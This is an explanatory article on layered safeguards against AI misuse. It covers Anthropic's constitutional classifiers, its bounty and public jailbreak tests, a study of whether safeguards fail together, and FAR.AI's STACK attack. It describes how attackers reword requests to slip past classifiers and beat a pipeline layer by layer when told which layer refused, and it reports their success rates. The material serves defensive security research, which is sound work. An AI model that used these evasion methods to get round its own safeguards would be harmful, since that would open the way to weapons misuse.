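# Layered safeguards against AI misuse: constitutional classifiers and the STACK study

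## What layered safeguards are and when a second layer helps

Companies that develop advanced AI models try to stop people from using them to do serious harm, such as building chemical or biological weapons. They often put several checks around the model, so that a harmful exchange has to get past all of them. The model and the checks before and after it form a safeguard pipeline. The International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, listed such layering among the strategies developers were adopting. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) named Anthropic and OpenAI as companies already guarding Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 this way.

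A pipeline acts on each request, but developers have other tools too. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, also covers filtering the training data, controlling who gets access, and testing models before release.

### One harmful request and one legitimate one

The basic pipeline has three parts. An input classifier, a separate model that is usually smaller than the one it guards, scores the user's request from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks. The request then goes to the answering model, which its developer has trained to decline harmful requests (refusal training). An output classifier then scores the answer. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers follow this design.

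Suppose someone wants instructions for making a nerve agent, and the input and output classifiers each block anything that scores 0.5 or more. (The scores here are invented.) A plainly worded request scores 0.97, so the input classifier blocks it. The person rewords it until the score drops to 0.3, and it reaches the model, which may still refuse. If the model complies, the output classifier scores the answer, which can look much more harmful than the disguised question. If the answer scores 0.8, the pipeline withholds it. The person gets the instructions only if the input classifier, the model's refusal training, and the output classifier all fail.

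A nursing student asks how hospitals treat nerve agent poisoning. The request scores 0.2 because it mentions the same chemicals, but that is under the threshold. The model answers, and the answer scores 0.3, so the student sees it. But all three checks had to let the exchange through, and a mistake by any one of them would have caused a false refusal, which is a block on a legitimate request or answer.

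McKenzie and colleagues write the release rule in one line. Call the request q and the model's answer m(q). The pipeline releases the answer, unchanged, only if

input score of q < input threshold, **and** output score of m(q) < output threshold.

Otherwise the user gets nothing. The rule doesn't include the model's own refusal because a refusal is a harmless answer, so it normally passes the output classifier. Lowering either threshold blocks more harmful text but also more legitimate text.

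The usual measure of a pipeline's robustness is the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a specified judge, often another language model, rates as harmful. McKenzie and colleagues' judge compares the answer with the attacker's original request, not the reworded version, so an attack fails if the rewording leads the model to answer a different, harmless question. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. The International AI Safety Report cited tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

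A classifier pipeline protects only models that a company runs on its own servers. The classifiers are separate programs, so anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can run the model without them. Refusal training does carry over, because it changes the weights themselves. IISD, a think tank, notes in its summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. The report's 2025 update put those models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. So even a perfect pipeline around a hosted model would probably keep a given capability out of reach only for a limited time.

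### Swiss cheese, and people who look for the holes

Defense in depth is the old engineering principle of using several barriers so that one failure doesn't cause the harm. It has a fairly strict meaning in nuclear safety, where the international standard, quoted in IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), calls for "consecutive and independent levels of protection". The hard part is making the levels independent. For example, small reactors on one site may share a control room or a reactor pool, and then a single event can disable protections that look separate.

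The popular image of layered safeguards is psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each barrier is a slice, its weaknesses are the holes, and harm happens when the holes in every slice line up. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) apply the model to AI, with the filters and the refusal training as slices. The model is less clear than it looks. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people who said they knew it well. Of these, 76 agreed that plugging a hole makes a system safer, but only 27 said the same of adding a slice.

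In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the holes open and close at random, and Perneger describes the model as drawing attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". But even when nobody acts deliberately, the holes in different slices line up more often than they would by chance, because one cause can open several of them. In an example from AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, a rushed technician mislabels an X-ray and a rushed surgeon doesn't notice, so both protections fail for the same reason.

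An adversary makes this worse by looking for weaknesses. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) consider a service that runs on many servers and survives as long as one of them does. If an attacker has to guess a separate strong password for each server, every added server adds to the work. But if all the servers share a software defect, an attacker who finds it can defeat the added servers with almost no extra work. An accident might hit a weakness one time in a thousand, while an attacker who has found it can exploit it every time until somebody fixes it.

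A layer has no fixed miss rate. A classifier that misses 10% of the harmful requests in a test set may miss far more of the requests that a determined attacker sends. An attacker may also be able to target the layers separately, as McKenzie and colleagues did in their STACK experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities are useful for reasoning about deliberate attacks, although some security engineers concluded otherwise. Their argument seems right, because the defender has to decide whether a second layer is worth adding without knowing what the next attack will be, even if the attacker knows exactly.

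### What a second layer buys

Say the first layer misses a share p₁ of harmful requests and the second misses a share p₂. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss the same request with probability p₁·p₂. In general the probability is

p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same requests.

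With p₁ = p₂ = 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. So:

- at ρ = 0, 1% of harmful requests get through;
- at ρ = 0.5, 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% get through;
- at ρ = 1, 10% get through and the second layer has bought nothing.

In the middle case, more than five times as much gets through as a developer would expect from multiplying the two rates, but that is still only slightly more than half of what gets through one layer. A second layer helps whenever it catches something the first one missed, and correlation only makes that gain smaller. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern in experiments where separate teams wrote versions of one program. The versions' failures were strongly correlated, but the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

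Two layers' misses can be correlated because the layers share a flaw, or just because some requests are hard for both. Suppose four in five harmful requests are easy to spot, and both layers always catch them. The fifth is hard, and each layer independently misses it half the time. Each layer then misses 10% of harmful requests overall. But 5% get past both layers, rather than the 1% given by multiplying their miss rates, because all the misses fall on the same hard requests. Littlewood and Strigini express this with a covariance term, which measures how far the requests that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other.

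Their equation also shows that two layers can block more than independent layers would. If the second layer is strong exactly where the first is weak, the correlation ρ falls below zero. With two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of about −0.11 would be enough to let nothing through. They call designing for this "tailored diversity", and it is a better reason to add an output classifier than simply having a second classifier, because the output classifier checks different text.

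Adding a second layer can also increase false refusals. If two independent layers each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests, a legitimate request passes both with probability 0.99 × 0.99, so together they block about 2%. If both layers wrongly block the same requests, the total stays near 1%. The differences between layers that make a second one useful against attackers therefore also tend to make it block more legitimate requests.

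### Measuring whether safeguards fail together

For years people recommended stacking safeguards because different mechanisms should make different mistakes. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested whether they do by putting seven safeguards around two open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and attacking them with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. One safeguard was a guard model, a language model trained to classify requests and answers. Two were activation probes, small classifiers that read the answering model's internal states. The others were two statistical filters on the request text, an added instruction encouraging refusal, and a method that alters several copies of the request and takes a vote among the answers.

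Their most useful contribution may be to separate three quantities that people tend to run together.

The first is whether the same topics are vulnerable. The attacker targets each safeguard separately, with prompts made for it, and the researchers compare which of the 100 requests succeeded. On Vicuna, pairs of safeguards other than the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard, and the results of any two runs correlated at 0.62 on average. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, and the three estimates behind it spanned a range of 0.094, so the data can't show that any two safeguards share a blind spot. The safeguards aren't independent, mostly because some requests are easier to get answered than others, as in the coin-flip example above. Adjusting for that difficulty removed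 71% of the correlation.

On Llama-2, which refuses much more readily, the attack on the bare model succeeded for only about 15% of requests. Agreement between repeated runs was too weak and inconsistent (correlations from 0.17 to 0.50) for us to draw any conclusion from the comparison on this model.

The formula instead describes whether the same input passes both layers. The researchers gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. On Vicuna, four of the seven returned the model's own answer almost every time. Two of those four blocked nothing, so their misses were perfectly correlated with each other and with those of an unprotected model. A high correlation in this test can simply mean that neither layer is blocking anything.

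The guard model blocked 786 of the 800. It also provided nearly all the protection in the main test, cutting attack success from 0.74 to 0.03. Only one other safeguard made a detectable difference, cutting it to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which another language model rewrote the requests, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. Its success was 0.19 against the guard model and only 0.22 against the unprotected model, so the guard model seems to have helped very little. The comparison is rough because the study's design generally gave attacks on a safeguard a head start over attacks on the unprotected model. Still, testing only the first attack would have greatly overstated the guard model's protection.

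What a developer really wants to know is how often the assembled stack fails when someone attacks the whole thing. The tempting shortcut is to test each layer alone and count only the requests that got past every one of them. On Vicuna the shortcut compared with the real stack like this:

| Measured on Vicuna | Estimated from single layers | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, all seven safeguards | 0.02 | 0.02 |
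| Attack success, six without the guard model | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| False refusals, all seven safeguards | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| False refusals, six without the guard model | 0.56 | 0.82 |

Attacks succeeded more often than estimated when the guard model was absent, and the same was true for all four pairs of safeguards that the researchers attacked as small stacks. With the guard model in place, attacks succeeded too rarely for the study to detect any difference between the estimated and actual success rates.

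Some of that gap probably comes from luck in the attacks, though a developer who relies on the shortcut is misled whatever the cause. By the same formula, two runs against the unprotected model that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on only about 67%, even without safeguards. Three of the four pair estimates were between 0.65 and 0.67. So requiring success in several separate runs makes a stack look stronger than it is, even if the layers do nothing.

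The assembled stack refused 23 of 100 legitimate requests that no safeguard refused when tested alone. Two of the seven safeguards change what the model generates, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. A pipeline whose classifiers only block text, and never alter it, should avoid this problem. The test was also harsh, because the benchmark's legitimate requests were written as counterparts to the harmful ones. One probe, set to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, blocked 26% of these legitimate requests.

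None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Combining all six safeguards other than the guard model did help, even though most of them were weak and they were certainly correlated. The rate let through was 0.57, compared with 0.65 for the best of the six alone.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to current systems. Both models date from 2023 and are tiny by today's standards, each attack used a single message, and Alotaibi and Ahmed make no claim about large commercial models. The scoring was also noisy. One author reread 618 answers, most of them chosen because the automated judges had trouble scoring them, and counted 494 as harmful, while the judges had counted 402. The large differences are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

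The method also works only when safeguards sometimes fail. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attack attempts, so there were no failures to correlate. It also refused all 500 legitimate requests, many of which the model already refused on its own.

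## Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers and how they were tested

In January 2025 Anthropic published a layered safeguard for a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the results of a large paid effort to break it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning single strategies that work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a domain. They chose that target because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed help with many questions and usually couldn't tell whether an answer was wrong, so getting one answer by luck would help much less.

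Anthropic built two versions of the classifiers. Human testers attacked the first, a prototype that blocked many ordinary requests. The second took less compute to run and blocked far fewer ordinary requests, but the evidence for how well it works comes mostly from automated tests.

### Training a classifier from written rules

A classifier constitution is a list of what a classifier should block and what it should let through. It is separate from the constitution that describes Claude's character. The published one covers chemical weapons. It lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. It also permits requests about counterfeiting money, because these classifiers guard against only one kind of harm.

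The researchers turned the list into training data with a helpful-only model, a version of Claude that had not been trained to refuse. It wrote requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers added variety by translating the examples, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. For the prototype, they also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They dropped this step for the second version because the supposedly benign examples it produced were too close to the forbidden categories and added noise to the data. They also mixed in pools of harmless text from contractors, not from customers' conversations.

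Adding the examples generated from the list of harmless topics improved the second version's robustness by over 40%, even though those examples contain no attacks. The examples helped because developers set a classifier's threshold by how much legitimate text it blocks. If the classifier gives ordinary chemistry high scores, developers have to raise the threshold, and more attacks score below it.

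The input classifier is a language model that reads the request and predicts a verdict as the next word. The output classifier reads the answer without the request, so it could easily miss harmful content in a code that only the request explains. The input classifier therefore also learns to block any attempt to set up a code for the answer, whatever the subject.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

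Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there.

In training, each example answer has a label y, which is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. For an answer of T tokens, the classifier learns by minimizing

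L = λ·L_NTP + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here pₜ is the score after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a wrong score, which is −ln(pₜ) if the answer is harmful and −ln(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless. L_NTP is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, and λ sets its weight. This term regularizes the training, meaning it discourages the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

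In use, a single high score ends the answer permanently. Using the raw score at each token, sₜ, as pₜ is the simplest choice, but it doesn't reflect this. For example, suppose a harmless answer of 100 tokens scores 0.1 throughout, except for 0.9 at token 20. With raw scores, the total BCE penalty is about 13, not much more than the 10.5 it would be without the jump, even though the jump would cut off a legitimate answer in use.

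The running maximum, mₜ, is the highest score so far. After token 20 it stays at 0.9 to the end, and the penalty rises to more than 180. The classifier therefore learns to give a high score only when it is confident about the whole answer. The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token then supplies a training signal, which can make learning unstable. Sharma and colleagues solved this by moving gradually from one to the other:

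pₜ = (1 − ω)·sₜ + ω·mₜ,

with ω rising from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

A classifier can also stop an answer too late. To check for this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, cut each one where the second version's output classifier would have stopped it, and had a language model judge whether the part a user would already have seen was harmful. The model judged that part harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17%.

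### The bounty test

Anthropic ran the human test over two months through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it covered, and $95,000 in total.

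To grade the testers' answers, the researchers collected answers to the same questions from a helpful-only model and used them to write a rubric of key details for each question. A language model then counted how many of those details appeared in each tester's answer. An answer earned the tester money if it scored at least half the average score of the helpful-only answers.

Testers submitted 113 reports, and 85 remained after the organizers removed those that were off-topic, replaced or otherwise not applicable. No report answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine answered more than six. No single report answered more than five questions with the model's full detail, and the best tester answered six across all their reports.

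Sharma and colleagues estimate that testers spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated this from usage logs, calibrated against the hours that 69 testers reported, which those testers may have overstated. The usual summary of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of the estimate.

The grading probably made the attackers look more successful than they were. In many of the best reports, attackers asked vaguer questions or drew out very long answers, and these answers earned rubric points without giving usable instructions. The questions also varied widely in difficulty. When half the detail was enough to count as a success, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different set of ten questions could have produced a different overall result.

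One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. A deployment fault had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it, because the classifiers themselves had worked. That is a fair way to judge the classifiers, but a real attacker could exploit a fault in any part of the system, so the "no universal jailbreak" result applies to the classifiers and not to the whole system as testers found it.

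The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Roughly speaking, an attacker's exchange had to look safer than nearly half of ordinary exchanges to get through. That refusal rate is too high for a commercial product, so the bounty showed how well classifiers can block attacks when refusing legitimate requests hardly matters.

### What each layer contributed

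To separate the effects of the layers, the researchers ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts against different setups. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer.

| Setup | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

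The 16% in the first row is surprisingly low, given that nothing stopped the model from answering. Sharma and colleagues think this is because testers changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards, so even a fully cooperative model often gave nothing harmful. The 0.5% should therefore be compared with the 16%, which means the full pipeline stopped about 97% of the attacks that could have worked.

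Refusal training seems to do almost nothing here, but the people who wrote these prompts already knew they had to get around it. It would surely stop many more requests if they were plainly worded. How much of the improvement is attributed to each classifier also depends on the order in which the researchers added them. They didn't report a result for the output classifier without the input classifier, and it might have accounted for most of the improvement if they had added it first.

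These rates are also per prompt. A rate of 0.5% means one harmful answer in 200 attempts. That is little protection against someone who can send thousands of prompts and needs only one answer, but it is better protection against someone who needs reliable answers to dozens of questions.

### The second version

For the second version, the researchers trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a longer list of harmless topics and more varied training data. They tested it on 10,000 synthetic attacks aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions, according to Anthropic's own paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Against a refusal-trained Claude, 86% of the attacks succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

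Attacks on a refusal-trained Claude without classifiers succeeded 14% of the time in one test and 86% in the other, and neither figure is the model's "true" rate. Most of the difference probably comes from the prompts. For the latter test, the researchers removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so nearly all the remaining prompts were working attacks. They also lowered the bar for success. An answer previously had to contain half the detail of the helpful-only model's answer, but now it had to cover only a quarter of that answer's topics, including at least two harmful ones.

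In the automated test, 5,681 of the attacks used techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, which made the test stricter. But they set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false refusals. That may have made the result look better than it should, though probably not by much, since they had only two thresholds to tune. A bigger weakness is that the test used a fixed list of attacks, which didn't change when the classifiers blocked them.

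These classifiers had far smaller drawbacks than the prototype. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not statistically significant. They also raised computing costs by 23.7%. The overall refusal rate understates the effect on chemists, the users most likely to run into the safeguard. On ordinary chemistry questions, the classifiers blocked another 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model already refused. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, they wrongly blocked 26%.

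### The public demonstration

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers for chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions in turn. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. (The count seems to leave out people who never passed the first question.)

Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one, while the other two had cleared every level with methods that weren't general enough to count as universal. It paid the four winners $55,000. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's later paper on a redesigned system, reports one universal jailbreak from a "bug bounty program". That program was almost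 certainly this demonstration, since the earlier HackerOne bounty found no universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, winners needed at least three hours of active effort to get the eighth. So a jailbreak that worked on most of the questions still needed adjusting for the next one.

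In the same report, Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks usually made the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, answers that passed contained less detail on average than an unguarded model's. But Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so they had no reason to improve their answers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that this loss of quality shrinks as models get stronger, and they recommend that developers stop counting on it for protection.

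### From test scores to a real project

Making a weapon takes many steps, so Sharma and colleagues built a simple model of what their results might mean for a project with N steps, all of which have to succeed. Someone with a fully detailed answer completes a step 95% of the time, and someone with half the detail completes it 50% of the time. Based on their best tester, they assumed that the safeguarded model gives full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the other 40%. The chance of finishing the whole project is then

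(0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50)ᴺ = 0.77ᴺ with safeguards, and 0.95ᴺ without.

For 50 steps, that is about 0.0002% compared with 7.7%, a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues ran simulations and reported a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

Almost all of this comes from the assumption that the steps are independent. Suppose instead that a jailbreak either works on the whole project or doesn't, with a 60% chance of full detail on every step and a 40% chance of half detail on every step. The average quality of the answers is the same as before, but the chance of finishing is now about 4.6%, and the safeguards cut the risk by a factor of only 1.7. This is an extreme case, but a universal jailbreak by definition works across questions, so it is the case the classifiers are meant to prevent.

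If people notice a failed step and get one more independent try at it, whether or not safeguards are in place, the reduction over 50 steps falls from 36,000-fold to about 13-fold.

One strength of the model is that its inputs favor the attacker. They come from the best of more than a hundred testers, who could pool several reports and had feedback from the grader. Sharma and colleagues also call the model illustrative and acknowledge that real steps depend on each other and that people recover from mistakes. Still, a figure that can fall from tens of thousands to below two when one assumption changes shouldn't influence a decision about whether to release an AI model.

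A more robust approach is to measure delay. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) have testers record how long they take to get each harmful request answered. If a project needs r requests and an attacker can make Q requests a day without safeguards, the project takes r/Q days. Safeguards increase this to r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past them. The developer then compares the total with estimates of how long attackers would be willing to continue.

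The demonstration's figures fit this approach fairly well. If a jailbreak takes 50 hours to find and three more hours for each of 50 questions, the safeguards add 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. That might deter some people but not others. The total leaves out account bans and any repairs made to the classifiers during that time. Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but testers can measure its main quantity directly.

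### What time-limited testing can show

McKenzie and colleagues, led by staff at the research organization FAR.AI, object to relying on the bounty. They accept that it may be a good guide to attacks of low or medium sophistication, but warn that a time-limited exercise "could severely overestimate system security". Real attackers have no deadline, and some may develop methods specifically for layered systems, as FAR.AI later did.

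The main reply is that testers had advantages that real attackers lack. Anthropic told the bounty participants how the system was built and, for most of the program, which of their answers had passed. In the demonstration, an automatic grader checked each answer, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could repair weaknesses as they appeared. It later tested such repairs on past red-teaming data, where training on variations of the first half of the attacks cut the success rate on the second half from 11% to 0.53%.

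Giving testers a head start is a sensible way to make up for limited time. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind does this because real attackers might put in much more effort than testers do. Human testers are still hard to replace. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an automated search broke 69% of a selected set of cases, while human testers as a group broke all of them.

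But a head start can't fully replace time. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have reported that nobody cleared all eight levels. The bounty's result of zero universal jailbreaks is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it hardly differs from the demonstration's result of one. If universal jailbreaks turned up at the demonstration's rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time. This is only a rough guide, since the two systems and their questions differed.

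Payment rules also limited the search. Bounty testers were paid for answers with only half the detail sought, so they had little reason to look for better attacks. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, about its work with American and British government testers, that sustained collaboration uncovers more complex weaknesses than single evaluations do. Clymer and colleagues want developers to keep testing for as long as a model is in use and to allow months for each search.

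Later work has supported FAR.AI's objection. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developed a fully automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers, even though the attacker could see only whether the system had blocked an input. The 2025 tests are still good evidence that breaking the classifiers by hand took skilled people days of work, but they couldn't establish a limit on what someone with a better method could do.

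## The STACK experiment: attacking a pipeline one layer at a time

FAR.AI followed up its objection to time-limited red teaming by building its own pipeline and designing an attack for it called STACK, short for "staged attack". It worked with researchers from UK AISI, which also funded the study. The team released its results in June 2025, and the paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

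Most earlier jailbreaks targeted a single model. Wording that gets a model to answer may not get past a classifier, so a pipeline may stop such an attack only because the attack wasn't designed to beat a pipeline. *The Attacker Moves Second* makes the same criticism of tests of AI defenses in general, saying that researchers tend to reuse attacks from earlier work without adapting them to the defense. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, one activation probe scored harmful requests above harmless ones about 93% of the time on ordinary prompts, but it blocked none of the attack prompts because the attack had moved their scores into the harmless range.

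### The test pipeline

The researchers built their pipeline around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They put an input classifier before it and an output classifier after it, much like Anthropic's design. Every classifier was smaller than Qwen3-14B, since a company would want its checks to be cheap and fast. They left out classifiers that read the request and the answer together, because wording that fools the input classifier might fool one of those too.

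To compare classifiers fairly, McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each pipeline blocked 15% of a set of harmless requests, with the input and output classifiers blocking similar shares. They call this rate impractically high for most products, and it favors the defender.

The researchers used two sets of harmful requests. StrongREJECT, an existing benchmark, has 313 requests on topics such as illegal goods, violence, harassment and disinformation. Many are dual-use, meaning someone could ask for nearly the same information for a good reason. If an attacker rewords a dual-use request to sound innocent and gets a useful answer, it isn't clear that any safeguard has failed.

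FAR.AI made the second set to avoid this problem. As Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) describe in *ClearHarm*, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what kinds of request a model should always refuse. They picked five of its suggestions (biological, chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons, and malicious code) and had Claude write requests whose answers would be useful only for causing harm. This produced 179 requests, enough for a test but not for training.

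GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the answers. It counted an answer as a success for the attacker only if it wasn't a refusal and scored five out of five for both how specific and how convincing it was. This standard is stricter than those used by several judges in earlier work, but it doesn't test whether the instructions would work, so a confident, detailed and wrong answer could still count.

### A general-purpose model beat the specialists

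The researchers first tried three standard attacks. One made random changes to the text of a request, another rewrote it and placed it inside an ordinary task, and the third paraphrased it using persuasion techniques. The number of attempts per request ranged from 40 for the persuasion attack to 1,000 for the random changes, and an attack succeeded on a request if any attempt worked.

The persuasion attack was the strongest overall against the protected model. These are its success rates with different classifiers around Qwen3-14B:

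| Input and output classifiers | StrongREJECT | ClearHarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 57% | 84% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 47% | 77% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 64% |
| ShieldGemma | 24% | 13% |
| Qwen3 with examples | 33% | 1% |
| Gemma 2 with examples | 12% | 0% |

Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are purpose-built safeguard models. The last two rows are general-purpose chat models that the researchers turned into classifiers with a short instruction and a couple of examples. The Gemma 2 version did best, holding all three attacks to 0% on ClearHarm. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google made by training the same Gemma 2 model further as a safeguard.

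The instruction may explain part of this. It told Gemma 2 to ignore any reason the user gave and consider only whether the information would help someone do harm, which is a sensible defense against an attack that relies on good reasons. The comparison may also have been a little unfair to some of the specialized safeguard models, because the researchers left the request blank for those designed to read it alongside the answer.

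Hollinsworth and colleagues introduced ClearHarm as a harder test for attackers, but it was harder than StrongREJECT only when the classifiers were good. The unprotected model and the pipelines with the three weakest classifiers failed more often on ClearHarm. This makes some sense, since requests with no innocent reading are easier for a good classifier to catch, while a poor one may miss them anyway.

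With 179 requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2% on similar requests. This is still impressive for a defense that needed no training. A developer who had stopped testing here could easily have concluded that the pipeline was secure.

### What an attacker can see

In a staged attack, the attacker finds a way past each layer separately, then combines these methods in a single request. The difficulty depends on what the attacker can observe, which McKenzie and colleagues describe on two scales.

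One way attackers differ is in how well they can separate the layers. At one end, the attacker can run each layer alone. This matters when the attacker has full access to a similar pipeline and can practice on it. With the same access to the real system, the attacker could run the answering model directly and wouldn't need to get past the classifiers. In the middle, every request has to go through the whole pipeline, but the attacker can tell which layer refused. At the other end, the attacker learns only whether the request succeeded.

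The other scale is how much the attacker can see inside a layer. With black-box access, the attacker sees only whether a classifier accepted or rejected a text. With white-box access, the attacker can also see its scores and internal workings. A score is much more useful than a yes or no because it shows whether a failed attempt came close.

An attacker can need far fewer tries if each refusal reveals which layer caused it. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipeline has three layers and the attacker has 100 possible disguises for each, only one of which works. If refusals identify the layer, the attacker can solve the layers one at a time, in at most about 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 tries. If the attacker sees only overall success, a correct disguise for the first layer looks like a failure until the other two are also correct, so the attacker may have to try all 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 combinations.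 A fourth layer would add up to 100 tries in the first case and multiply the maximum by 100 in the second.

Real searches don't fit either figure exactly. Disguises can interfere with each other, so one that gets past the output classifier may trigger the input classifier or distract the model from the question. This raises the number of attempts above 300. If a layer blocks every attempt, the attacker also can't tell which one came closest, so an automated search can fail.

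More than one disguise may work against each layer, which would also bring the average below a million tries. If ten out of every 100 worked, an attacker would need roughly 30 tries on average when the system reveals which layer blocked each one, and 1,000 when it doesn't. Hiding the layer would make the search about 33 times longer, rather than more than 3,000, so it helps most when each layer is already hard to beat. One disguise may also beat several layers if they share weaknesses, and an attacker can do much of the searching on another system.

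### Results with and without that information

The main attack assumed that the attacker had black-box access and could tell which layer had refused a request. With 40 attempts per request, as before, it succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests against the Gemma 2 pipeline, compared with 0% for the standard attacks. Computing for the search cost about $1,000, not counting what the researchers call considerable spending on getting the method to work.

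The 71% comes from the best of four variants. The others did worse, even though each of their parts worked on its own. Reporting the best result is reasonable for a security test, because a real attacker would also keep whatever worked best, but 71% overstates what a typical run of the method would achieve. The researchers had developed the ways past the classifiers on other harmful requests, so the attack carried over to requests it wasn't built on. It also worked when they swapped in three other answering models or used StrongREJECT, with success rates above 30% in every case.

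The persuasion attack succeeded on 99% of the same requests when the model had no classifiers, so the pipeline still made a difference. But the best variant's success rate was close to what the same staged attack achieved on the unprotected model, so the classifiers themselves caught little of what it sent. Most of the drop from 99% came from the extra material needed to fool the classifiers, which made the model's answers less helpful or less relevant. McKenzie and colleagues think a future version of the attack could reduce this interference by optimizing its parts together, so developers probably shouldn't rely on the interference for protection.

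For the second attack, the researchers assumed that the attacker couldn't tell which layer of the target had refused. They prepared the attack on a different pipeline, which had Qwen3 models as classifiers and much simpler instructions, and then ran it against the Gemma 2 pipeline. It succeeded on 33% of ClearHarm requests and cost about $30 in computing.

For the 33% result, the researchers saved time by checking versions against the target's individual classifiers to choose which ones to use. An attacker in this position couldn't do that. The researchers argue that the attacker could instead choose by testing combinations on the whole pipeline. This is plausible, but it would take more tries, and they didn't test it.

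The gap between 71% and 33% also doesn't isolate the value of knowing which layer refused, because the two attacks differed in several other ways, including how much computing they used. To measure that value directly, researchers would need to run the same search twice against one pipeline, once with the refusing layer revealed and once with it hidden.

### Limits in both directions

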